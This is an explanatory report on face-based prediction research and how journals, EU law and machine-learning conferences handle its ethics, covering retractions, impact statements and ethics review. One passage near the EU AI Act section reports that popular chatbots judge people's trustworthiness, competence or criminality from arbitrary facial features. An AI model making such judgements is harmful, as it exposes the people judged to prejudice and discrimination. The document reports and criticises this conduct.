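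A second study, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024), dealt with this problem directly by using laboratory photographs of 591 people recruited at a private American university. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed their jewellery, shaved any facial hair, pinned back their hair and wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean. They sat at a fixed distance from one camera and relaxed their faces. They had given informed consent, and Stanford's review board had approved the work.

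As in the sexual orientation study, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the output of an existing face-recognition network, this time to predict each person's score on a scale from conservative to liberal. In the main test, they first removed the part of the score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They also asked people on Mechanical Turk to guess, and tried the model on official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians.

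| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with political orientation |
|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity only | 0.23 |
| Face, with those three removed | 0.22 |
| Face plus those three | 0.31 |
| One human rater | 0.02 |
| Average of 11 human raters | 0.21 |
| Face model applied to politicians | 0.13 |

The data from Kosinski and colleagues don't show that people do as well as the algorithm, although the abstract says they do. The human correlation of 0.21 was the highest of 15 results, obtained by averaging the guesses of one to 15 raters, and was based on 145 faces. Averaging several guesses should improve accuracy, but with 13 raters the correlation fell to 0.02, on only 59 faces.

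The algorithm's result is more solid, and the politicians' portraits are a useful check because they came from a separate source. The only visible difference the researchers could identify was that liberals tended to have slightly smaller lower faces.

Ancestry may still explain part of the result, because the study recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not. The results were similar among the white participants alone, but white Americans of different ancestry can differ in both their faces and their politics.

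### What a correlation of 0.22 means for one person

A correlation of 0 means the prediction is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, which here is about 5%. Guessing the average score for everybody, without the photographs, would give a typical error of 1 on the study's scale. Using the photographs reduced the error only to 0.976.

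Suppose an employer wants to know only whether a job applicant belongs to the more liberal half of the group. A coin toss is right 50% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, a prediction with a correlation of 0.22 is right this often:

1/2 + arcsin(0.22) ÷ π ≈ 0.57

So the employer would misjudge 43 applicants in 100. The figure is approximate because most participants were liberal and their scores do not follow a neat curve.

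Kosinski and colleagues accept that their algorithm cannot establish what any one person believes. They compare its accuracy to that of job interviews, which predict success at work with a correlation of about 0.20, and argue that weak predictions can still matter when applied to millions of people. A political campaign might find 57% accuracy useful if the photographs were free, though postcodes or donation records would probably be better predictors. The finding is stronger evidence of a weak link between faces and politics than of a serious new threat to political privacy.

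### Personality scores for MBA graduates

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used the LinkedIn portraits of 96,909 people who had graduated from leading American MBA programmes since 2000. Software scored each face on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers then compared the scores with the graduates' schools, jobs and pay.

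Guenzel and colleagues used software that Kachur and colleagues had trained on photographs that volunteers submitted along with their answers to a personality questionnaire. In Kachur and colleagues' tests, the correlations between the software's scores and people's own answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait. Guenzel and colleagues point out that co-workers do only a little better, at 0.30 to 0.41.

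For each outcome, the researchers worked out which mix of traits went with better results, ranked the graduates by that mix, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. These are their estimates for pay in the first job after the MBA, next to the racial pay gaps in the same population:

| Difference in first-job pay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom fifths, no controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
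| The same, with controls for school, race, age, attractiveness and picture quality | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| The same, with a further control for type of job | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| White and Black graduates | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| White and Asian graduates | 1.9% | 3.8% |

With the first set of controls, the gap comes to about $6,500 a year at average pay. A quarter of the men earned less than about $89,000 and another quarter more than about $179,000, so pay differences among graduates are many times larger than the gap, which is little help in predicting any one graduate's pay. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leave most of the variation unexplained, but reply that this is also true of a school's ranking, which employers use anyway.

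The pay figures are also estimates, which Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the data, bases on job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore cannot show whether two people with the same title at the same firm earn different amounts, or whether personality explains any difference.

A bigger problem is that the scores may not measure personality. Even for the best-predicted trait, a correlation of 0.36 means that people's own answers account for only 13% of the variation in the software's scores. The other 87% may be what predicts the jobs. For example, graduates from rich families may have better photographers. Recruiters may also prefer certain faces, so Todorov's point about first impressions applies here too.

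Guenzel and colleagues anticipated some of this. They controlled for smiling, glasses, blur and signs of digital editing, and found that scores from LinkedIn photographs closely matched scores from student directory photographs taken about eight years earlier. This is good evidence that the scores are stable, but it doesn't show that they measure personality, since a face that recruiters like will also look much the same after eight years. The researchers include other people's perceptions among the possible explanations and leave it to other researchers to identify the mechanism.

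Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025) called the paper impressive, but Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* grouped it with the criminality and sexual orientation studies. Futurism's *Phun With Phrenology* complained that it built on "ethically dubious scholarship".

The 2025 abstract described the scores as "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", but the introduction denied any intention to advocate their use in hiring. The introduction also included a good argument against such use. A company can adjust its software to pick equal shares of each race and sex, but it would still be rejecting some white men, for example, because of their faces. Applicants who worked on their personalities would get no credit, because their faces would not change.

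The abstract of the latest version, a 2026 NBER working paper, no longer includes the phrase about wide adoption. The paper now also reports that people earn more when the traits inferred from their photos suit their occupation, and it warns about the growing use of such scores in hiring. As a working paper, it did not need a journal's approval to be released. Another working paper, *Facial Expressions as Signals of Human Capital*, already cites it.

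### The autism photographs

The autism papers used much weaker data. In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded more than 2,900 pictures of children's faces from the web, labelled half of them autistic and half not, and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning. Dozens of research groups trained neural networks on the pictures.

According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, the publisher found the problem in autumn 2025 through two papers that used Piosenka's pictures. Its integrity team was about to investigate one when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, reported the other for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. The team then searched for other publications that used the pictures and decided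 to retract 38 papers, conference papers and book chapters.

Tim Kersjes, who leads such investigations at Springer Nature, gave two reasons: the dataset was unreliable, and its creator had collected the images without ethical approval or consent. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, had downloaded the pictures and called the method "absolute bonkers". Nobody knows who the children are, so nobody can check whether any of them has autism.

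The photographs also have the fault that ruined the criminality papers. According to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026), Kersjes told MedPage Today that the photographs of the autistic group came from websites about autism and those of the control group from elsewhere on the internet. Reviewers applying Bowyer and colleagues' rule about photograph sources would have rejected these papers.

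Unlike the retraction of Hashemi and Hall's paper, this one stated that the results were unsound. This was an easier judgement for an editor to make, because Springer Nature only had to decide whether anyone had checked the labels, not whether autism shows in the face. One decision about the dataset also covered all 38 publications, whereas in the DNA cases editors had to seek consent documents for each paper.

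The publisher went further than usual and removed 37 of the 38 papers from its website, leaving only their titles, authors and retraction notes. The families of the children pictured probably never agreed to the use of the pictures, so removal protects the children better than a "retracted" label would.

Other publishers reacted differently to the same pictures. Medical Brief reported in March 2026 that the IEEE had put expressions of concern on 25 articles, while dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no notice. In *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, a scathing blog post on the affair, Smut Clyde (2026) lists two papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted and removed, and one in Elsevier's *Heliyon* that received only an expression of concern. Frontiers had earlier retracted an autism paper on purely scientific grounds, stating in its *Retraction* notice that the study design could not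 justify the conclusions.

These problems were easy to spot, and a Kaggle user had complained about consent and reliability in a comment under the dataset. Piosenka replied that the images were public and asked how anyone could be more ethical than by trying to detect autism early. Kaggle had taken the dataset down by May 2022, but Piosenka put it on Google Drive and other users uploaded copies, including one enlarged to 3,374 pictures. Kersjes said that editors and reviewers should catch such problems, which they had failed to do dozens of times. He suggested that computer scientists may be less alert to consent and privacy than psychiatrists or paediatricians.

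### Two arguments for treating these studies alike

In "Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence", Stark and Hutson argue that all such systems are physiognomic AI, which they define as the use of software to infer or rank people's character, abilities, protected status or future prospects from their bodies or behaviour. In their view, sorting people this way is itself wrong, so a more accurate system or a fairer dataset would not fix the problem. They want American lawmakers to treat the practice as unfair and deceptive in itself, restrict it through biometric privacy law, and ban it in places open to the public.

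In "The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions", Andrews, Smart and Birhane argue that machine learning brings baseless ideas back into the scientific literature, and that the bad science and the social harm are connected. They call the result "ML-laundered junk science". A classifier can make an old prejudice look like a neutral measurement, even though people chose the labels and the photographs. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay*, critics had already made this charge against the software behind the MBA study, listing Kachur and colleagues' paper among about two dozen "ML-laundered" ones.

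The charge of junk science fits the autism papers fully and the MBA study partly, but the 2024 politics study is harder to dismiss, because its authors controlled the photographs and did not overstate the small effect they found. Stark and Hutson's argument does not depend on whether the software works, so it still applies to that study. But people who think true findings are worth publishing will not accept it as a reason for a journal to reject one.

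In *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, Guest (2022) criticizes a study by Safra and colleagues both for confounds in its analysis and for its parallels with physiognomy. They had used an algorithm to rate the trustworthiness of faces in portraits painted since 1500, and took the rising ratings as evidence that people had come to trust one another more. The danger is less obvious here because the sitters are long dead, but someone might later use the same kind of tool to rate living people.

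Recent work on face width supports the complaint about recycled ideas. For years psychologists have treated the ratio of a face's width to its height as a sign of male aggression. *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, 2026) reports an evaluation that found no difference in this ratio between men and women, which undermines the usual explanation that the ratio signals masculinity. Kosinski and colleagues found that it did not predict politics. Two weeks after Petrova's article, the same website covered a study that found national leaders with wider faces were slightly more likely to start military conflicts (Dolan, 2026, *The shape of a leader's face*). Both findings could be right, because the ratio could predict behaviour without differing between the sexes.

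### Medical uses of faces

Some conditions do show in the face, which is the obvious objection to a blanket condemnation. Down syndrome usually changes the shape of the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and heavy drinking in pregnancy can leave a child with a thin upper lip and a smooth groove above it. Doctors have used such signs for decades, and software that helps them notice a rare genetic disorder could spare a family years of uncertainty. Stark and Hutson's definition, read literally, could cover this software too.

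Diagnosing genetic syndromes with the help of face photographs differs from physiognomy mostly because there is evidence outside the photograph. Down syndrome has a known cause that affects both the face and the rest of the body. A doctor who suspects it can order a chromosome test, which also gives researchers reliable labels for their training pictures. The doctor uses the face only to decide whether to test, not to make the diagnosis. An employer who uses software to judge conscientiousness from a portrait has no such test and would probably never learn about the good applicants the software rejected.

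Autism lies between these cases. Bishop and Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, say that doctors cannot diagnose it from facial features and rely on assessing behaviour. But Alvares considers the link between faces and autism a legitimate subject, because the face and brain develop at around the same time before birth. To study it, researchers would need a large set of standardised pictures, families' consent and clinically confirmed diagnoses. A ban on the subject would block such a study as well as Piosenka's imitators, but a check on the data would allow the study.

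A dataset can be bad even when the medical sign it is meant to show is real. A drooping face is a well-known symptom of stroke, but Smut Clyde describes a Kaggle collection of 1,024 "stroke faces" from Google Images that included celebrities, a crying infant, drawings and before-and-after pictures from a plastic surgeon's website. *Scientific Reports* has attached a warning to a 2025 paper that used it. Clinical validation also does not prevent misuse. The same software that helps a geneticist could help an insurer pick out disabled customers from their photographs.

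### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling or using a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A campaign that ran Kosinski's method on voters' profile pictures would fall under the ban. The ban exempts some sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

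The same article prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. This ban would almost certainly have covered the Harrisburg software, which was supposed to work from a photograph alone. Because of the word "solely", the police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

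The list of traits does not include personality or health. A company that scored applicants' conscientiousness from their portraits would instead fall under the act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover recruitment and require measures such as documentation and human oversight. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

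The act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The act would therefore not have prohibited Kosinski's studies in Europe. This answers part of the academic-freedom objection to the Harrisburg letter, since scientists can still investigate a subject whose commercial use is illegal. Because of this exemption, the act also does not help journals and conferences decide what to publish, and people can use a published method in countries with no such law.

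People may no longer need a published method to judge someone from their face, and no editor or reviewer can intervene when they ask a chatbot instead. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study which found that popular chatbots rely on arbitrary facial features when they judge whether someone is trustworthy, competent or likely to commit crimes. Companies sell these chatbots for general purposes, so the ban would more naturally apply to a business or police force that asked for such a judgement and acted on it than to the chatbot's maker.

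## Statements of broader impact written by authors

Several machine-learning conferences have asked authors to write a broader-impact statement, a passage describing the possible social consequences of their research, including any harm it might do. Most of the evidence about these statements comes from NeurIPS, which made them compulsory in 2020 and dropped the requirement a year later.

### The 2018 proposal

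Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* that peer reviewers enforce statements of broader impact. They first published the proposal in 2018 as a blog post for the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. They complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms, which they likened to medical researchers describing what a treatment cures without mentioning its side effects.

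They proposed that reviewers require authors to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Someone who improved software for generating fake video, for example, would have to discuss how it could affect privacy and democratic debate, and cite evidence. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Reviewers could start with the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

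Under this proposal, reviewers would reject papers that left out harms. Hecht and colleagues imagined a paper that predicts illness from people's social media posts without discussing privacy or discrimination. Reviewers should reject it, they wrote, for describing its impacts inaccurately. But they thought a conference should still publish a paper if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good, even allowing for future research and laws. Researchers who kept choosing antisocial projects should later find it harder to get a job or tenure. Hecht and colleagues were stricter about grant proposals because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that will hurt them.

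An ethnicity classifier could therefore pass review if the researchers wrote candidly that police might use it against a minority.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, especially in grant applications. This is a good answer to researchers who promise benefits such as better health care, but it is weaker for a mathematician who promises none. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than no statement.

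Reviewers cannot enforce anything on a preprint that nobody has submitted for review, so Hecht and colleagues wanted technology journalists to ask researchers and companies about the downsides of their work. Some of the group would have preferred journalists not to cover preprints at all.

### What NeurIPS required in 2020

In its call for papers in early 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors had to discuss both good and bad outcomes. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* reported that they would also have to declare financial conflicts of interest.

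In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) explained the details:

- Authors had to include the section in the version they submitted for review, and again in the final version of an accepted paper. It did not count towards the limit of eight pages.
- They could write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was "very theoretical or is general enough that there is no particular application foreseen".
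- Reviewers would check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of this section.

NeurIPS even supplied a sentence for theoretical papers, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

The call for papers also warned that NeurIPS might reject a submission for ethical reasons, whatever its scientific quality (quoted by Ofer in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*). The program chairs would not reject a paper just because its impact statement was badly written, and Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, thought that the two rules invited confusion. The rules are compatible, since the chairs could still reject a paper because the research itself was unethical. But together they gave authors a reason to be vague,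 because a frank statement might draw a reviewer's attention to an ethical problem, while a careless one could not by itself get a paper rejected. NeurIPS was also piloting ethics review that year, which added to the risk of being frank.

### How a statement might change research

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, by Carina Prunkl and colleagues, describes the possible benefits of these statements. One is that writing a statement makes researchers think about the consequences of their work. By the time they submit a paper the experiments are over, so the main decision left about that project is what to release. They could still withhold the trained weights or drop a questionable dataset. A larger effect would have to come in later projects, if researchers who had thought about misuse chose different problems.

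Researchers know the limits of their methods better than most officials do, so their statements could also give lawmakers early warning and more time to respond. Someone who read hundreds of statements could see which dangers researchers in a field recognise and which they overlook.

Finally, a statement leaves a record, so someone who has named a danger in print cannot later say that it was unforeseeable. Nanayakkara and colleagues use the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between negligence, which is failing to foresee and reduce an unreasonable risk, and recklessness, which is going ahead in spite of one. Under the NeurIPS rule, the researchers who studied Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces would have had to address the harms, and critics could have held them to what they wrote.

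Prunkl and colleagues compared the new requirement with older checks:

| Check | Research covered | Consequences considered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | Studies of human subjects | Good and bad effects of the research process itself | Before the work |
| Funders' impact requirements | All applications | Wider effects, mainly good | Before the work |
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | All but very theoretical papers | Wider effects, good and bad | After the work |

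The NeurIPS statement had the widest scope of the three, but it came too late to prevent the research.

### Reasons to expect little

Predicting how a general method will be used is hard even for social scientists who specialise in such predictions, and computer scientists are rarely trained to make them. Prunkl and colleagues feared that asking computer scientists to do so in a paragraph would trivialise the subject. They compared it to asking an ethicist to add a note on whether an algorithm is computationally feasible.

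In a British experiment, nanoscientists applying for a grant had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety. Few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later told interviewers that they had felt "out of their depth", and those who had considered larger risks had brought in specialists from other fields. The applicants were writing before the work began, when they could still have changed it, so the late timing of the NeurIPS broader impact statement was not the only obstacle to identifying wider risks.

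Researchers also have little incentive to write the statement well, because it takes time away from the experiments, which matter far more to reviewers. They may prefer to mention small risks that do not threaten their employer, and a company has commercial and legal reasons to discourage its staff from writing about large ones. A statement written as a formality could do some harm, because readers may assume that someone has seriously considered the risks. The British research funder UKRI dropped a separate impact section from its applications because it wanted researchers to consider impact throughout the proposal.

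An impact statement can also make flawed research sound more impressive, because authors write it assuming their results are correct. If they have overlooked a confound, they will describe the dangers of an accurate detector when theirs may be useless. Wang and Kosinski, like Hashemi and Hall, warned readers about their own face classifiers though no conference required it, but the warnings did not address the critics' objections.

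### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had opted out. They found that 185 papers, or 10%, had opted out, though this figure is approximate because 74 of the short statements were ambiguous.

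Authors in theoretical fields opted out most often, as the rule allowed:

| Primary subject | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Most teams had nobody to spare for this work, but some of the GPT-3 paper's many authors had worked mainly on these questions, which supports the British finding that specialists help.

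Impact statements in the 96 papers that Ashurst and colleagues classed as computer vision, the field that includes face classifiers, averaged 166 words. Those in language-processing papers averaged 223, even without the GPT-3 statement. These lengths give no sign that the disputes over face recognition had made vision researchers unusually thorough, though writing shorter statements does not show that they thought less about harm.

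Ashurst and colleagues counted positive and negative words in the statements to find out whether authors played down harm. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" appeared 3.6 times. Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. They called the method a crude proxy, since a promise to improve health care is positive without containing any of the words. NeurIPS had also suggested wording that contained both "positive" and "negative", so the counts partly measure how many people copied it.

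Almost two in five of the papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. Only three had an author at an African institution. The statements are therefore a poor guide to the harms that people outside the main research centres would worry about.

Reading the statements gives a better idea of their contents than counting words. Nanayakkara and colleagues put the papers in random order and sorted the statements into themes, stopping after 300 because new ones were adding little. These are some of the subjects they found:

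| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| The environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |

Many of the statements counted in the table described benefits, so the table does not show how often authors warned of harm. Under privacy, for example, some authors wrote that their method would keep personal data on people's own devices, while others admitted that theirs could help with surveillance. The most common subject, efficiency, is usually a technical advantage, and authors often did not explain how it would affect society.

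Some authors denied that there was anything to discuss. One group wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research", and others copied the sentence that NeurIPS had provided. Another group argued that their method only improved on existing ones and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. That is sometimes true, but a series of small improvements can eventually produce software that works well enough for the police to buy, and every group that contributed, including the last, could have made the same argument.

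About a fifth of the statements recommended ways to use the work, or AI in general, safely and effectively. About a quarter indicated who should act on a recommendation, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or other researchers. Only a few authors offered to do something themselves.

### What authors thought of the task

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers reached through mailing lists and social media, 37 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. The great majority of these 37 spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed the statements had no influence on the reviews, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

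Some respondents valued the chance to reflect, while one commented, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another admitted to not having been "particularly rigorous about it". The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages may not hold for NeurIPS authors in general. But the low effort is consistent with the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found, and one would expect it from busy people who think nobody will evaluate what they write.

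When asked what would have helped, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements. Examples might improve the weakest statements, but people could also copy them.

### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

The NeurIPS 2021 program chairs replaced the compulsory broader impact section with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), they explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs also wanted authors to consider other matters, such as whether outsiders could reproduce the results, while writing the paper instead of at the end. They hoped to place a "minimal burden" on authors.

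Authors had to complete the checklist, but they no longer had to discuss impact. The checklist included a question on whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and the chairs wrote that "no" was sometimes acceptable and was not a ground for rejection. Reviewers were to reward authors for being open about harms, not punish them.

By asking only about negative impacts, NeurIPS made it harder for authors to fill the space with promises, and its instruction to reviewers gave authors less reason to fear being candid. But any discussion now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give societal impacts priority in the extra space. As Ashurst and colleagues pointed out, authors could still use the page for something else, and most researchers would rather add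 another experiment.

### The 2021 papers

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and "broader impact". They found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9%, whereas 90% of papers had made a real attempt at one the year before. The median statement in the main text was 113 words long, down from 136.

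The search may have missed some discussions that used other words. To check, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 remaining papers and found no such discussions. But if one in five of the remaining papers had contained a discussion, a sample of 12 would still have contained none about 7% of the time. The true share might be well above a third, but missed discussions could not explain a fall from 90%.

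The team then closely read a random sample of 231 statements. Although NeurIPS had asked about harm, 36% of the sample discussed benefits, usually alongside harms. Fourteen per cent mentioned malicious users. Authors repeatedly raised the same few dangers, especially fake video, fake news and surveillance. They often passed responsibility to practitioners, to their whole subfield or to future research.

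Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five (2.2%) described one that the researchers had put into practice. One of these five reported an algorithm that needed less computing power and so reduced the environmental harm from training, though researchers have other good reasons to want more efficient training.

The proposals varied greatly in quality. One group warned that others could use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. They proposed that someone ensure it "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts". The warning has some value, but the proposal would not protect anyone, because they did not explain who would do this or how.

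Liu and colleagues suggested that writing impact statements might backfire. Authors who write that they cannot control the harms of their work may become more convinced that they are not responsible for them. The study did not test this, since it examined only what people wrote.

The comparison between 2020 and 2021 shows that many authors stop writing about impact when they no longer have to, but not whether their statements had been useful. Some of the missing statements would probably have been paragraphs that took two hours to write and that their authors resented. Voluntary statements may be more sincere, but a voluntary rule also lets the people with the most to hide write nothing.

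### Current rules

NeurIPS has kept the checklist. Its 2026 handbook does not require a section called "broader impacts", but authors should still consider potential negative impacts. They may discuss these anywhere in the paper, within the page limit for the main text, or in the supplementary material if appropriate. Under the checklist instructions, NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review. Program chairs can easily enforce this rule, but they cannot easily ensure that authors think carefully about impacts.

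The wording of the question has varied, and in 2023 it began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). This gave authors a further reason to answer "n/a". Hullman, who worked on both studies with Nanayakkara, also noted that ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had recently introduced compulsory impact statements. The two conferences, which publish similar research, had therefore moved in opposite directions.

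NeurIPS now also has a code of ethics that lists dangers for authors to consider, including discrimination, harassment and physical injury. Parts of it go beyond disclosure and restrict research. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and under its code surveillance "should not be used to predict gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics". This seems to cover software that finds Uyghurs on street cameras. It is less clear whether it covers a study of photographs that people posted on their own dating profiles.

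Conferences on language processing share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which based their checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Since EMNLP 2025, these conferences have published the completed checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper, a change announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). At NeurIPS in 2021, authors could leave the checklist out of their accepted papers. Publication matters for accountability because critics need to read an author's answers to compare them with what later happened.

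### Did any research change?

These studies show fairly clearly what authors wrote, but provide very little evidence about whether writing it changed their research. The 2020 statements read as if authors wrote them near the end of their projects, which is unsurprising because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was already under way. Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote that it was too early to know whether the statements had shifted anyone's research, and suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether concerns from one year's statements appeared in the next year's projects.

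The closest thing to evidence of changed behaviour is a handful of 2021 papers in which researchers had implemented a safeguard, but nobody knows whether the checklist prompted them to do so. The survey respondents who valued the exercise said it made them think, but did not report abandoning or altering a project.

NeurIPS could run a better test by asking a random half of authors to write a full statement when they register a paper, leaving the other half with only the checklist, and comparing what the two groups release and work on over the next few years. Its program chairs already run randomised experiments on the review process, with approval from an institutional review board. The comparison would be imperfect because many researchers have co-authors who would be in the other group. The most important effect, researchers deciding not to start a project, would also be hard to detect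 because they seldom announce such decisions.

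## Ethics review by conferences

EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, published a paper in 2019 on software that predicts how long a Chinese court will send a defendant to prison. Researchers disagreed about whether the conference should have accepted it, and its rules gave reviewers no way to object on ethical grounds. The largest machine-learning and language conferences now let reviewers flag a paper for an ethics review by people with expertise in ethics, law or social impact. The conferences rarely reject a paper as a result. Different reviewers tend to flag different papers, and most authors who resubmit a flagged paper elsewhere do not change the criticised methods.

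### Predicting prison terms

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that read the prosecutors' account of a criminal case and predicted a prison term of up to 20 years for each charge. Chen and colleagues used 238,749 cases from the published records of the Supreme People's Court of China. They estimated the total sentence by averaging the longest term and the sum of all the terms, so two predicted terms of 12 months give (12 + 24) ÷ 2 = 18 months.

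The network's estimate of the total sentence was within 20% of the real one in only 40% of the test cases. Chen and colleagues still recommended using it when other judges check a presiding judge's decision, where it could serve as "one anonymous checker". If it had flagged every difference of more than 20%, it would have flagged about 60% of the sentences in the test.

The paper's ethics section warned that the network might learn past discrimination, that judges might rely on it too heavily, and that people could lose years of their lives because of mistakes.

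Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, did not think this was enough. They used the paper by Chen and colleagues as a test case to ask whether the conference should have published it, who should have decided, and on what basis. Most of their criticisms concerned how the research was conducted. Chen and colleagues had removed defendants' first names but left surnames and places, which could identify people from small communities or ethnic minorities. They also mentioned no ethics approval and no contact with defendants or court officials. If a court later quashed a conviction, the dataset would still present that person as guilty.

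Leins and colleagues also objected to the software's purpose. They worried less about misuse than about judges using it as intended. They thought algorithms should arguably have no part in decisions about people's freedom.

It is hard to say who should enforce such a view. Other researchers had already published papers based on similar Chinese court data at major conferences, so a rejection would have singled out one group for a common practice. Leins and colleagues replied that precedent should never excuse authors from thinking about data ethics. Lawmakers can also intervene, as France did in 2019 when it made some algorithmic analysis of judges' decisions a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

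The call for papers for EMNLP 2019 covered anonymity, duplicate submissions, originality and truthfulness, but not harm. For 2020, the conference asked authors to discuss any ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Leins and colleagues called this an important first step. But they doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the society behind EMNLP and several similar conferences, had the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should. They preferred a requirement that every new dataset come with a standard description, and perhaps that every release of code or a model come with a risk assessment.

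### From flag to decision

An ethics review usually starts when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper by ticking a box. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces ICML's 2026 review form, in which the flag is optional. Reviewers who use it can explain their concern and say what kind of expertise the paper needs, such as privacy or "inappropriate potential applications". NeurIPS now asks reviewers to flag only major concerns that would justify rejection if an ethics reviewer confirmed them.

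At some conferences, the chairs decide which flagged papers get a full ethics review. Five program chairs sorted 190 flagged papers for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference (ICLR, 2023). They sent a paper about a possibly biased model to the ethics committee only if someone had deployed the model or it could do immediate harm. This saved the committee time, but any harm from a published method usually comes later.

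Next, the chairs assign ethics reviewers. In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 of them, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021). An algorithm matched papers to reviewers by expertise and spread the work evenly. Each flagged paper was supposed to get two reviewers, and each reviewer had four or five papers.

In 2021, NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, had 38 ethics reviewers. To protect them, it did not let them review papers from their own countries. A reviewer in China, for example, might be afraid to criticise software that recognises Uyghurs.

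NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* asked ethics reviewers to "validate or disprove" an ethical concern and suggest ways of reducing the risk, but did not require authors to eliminate it.

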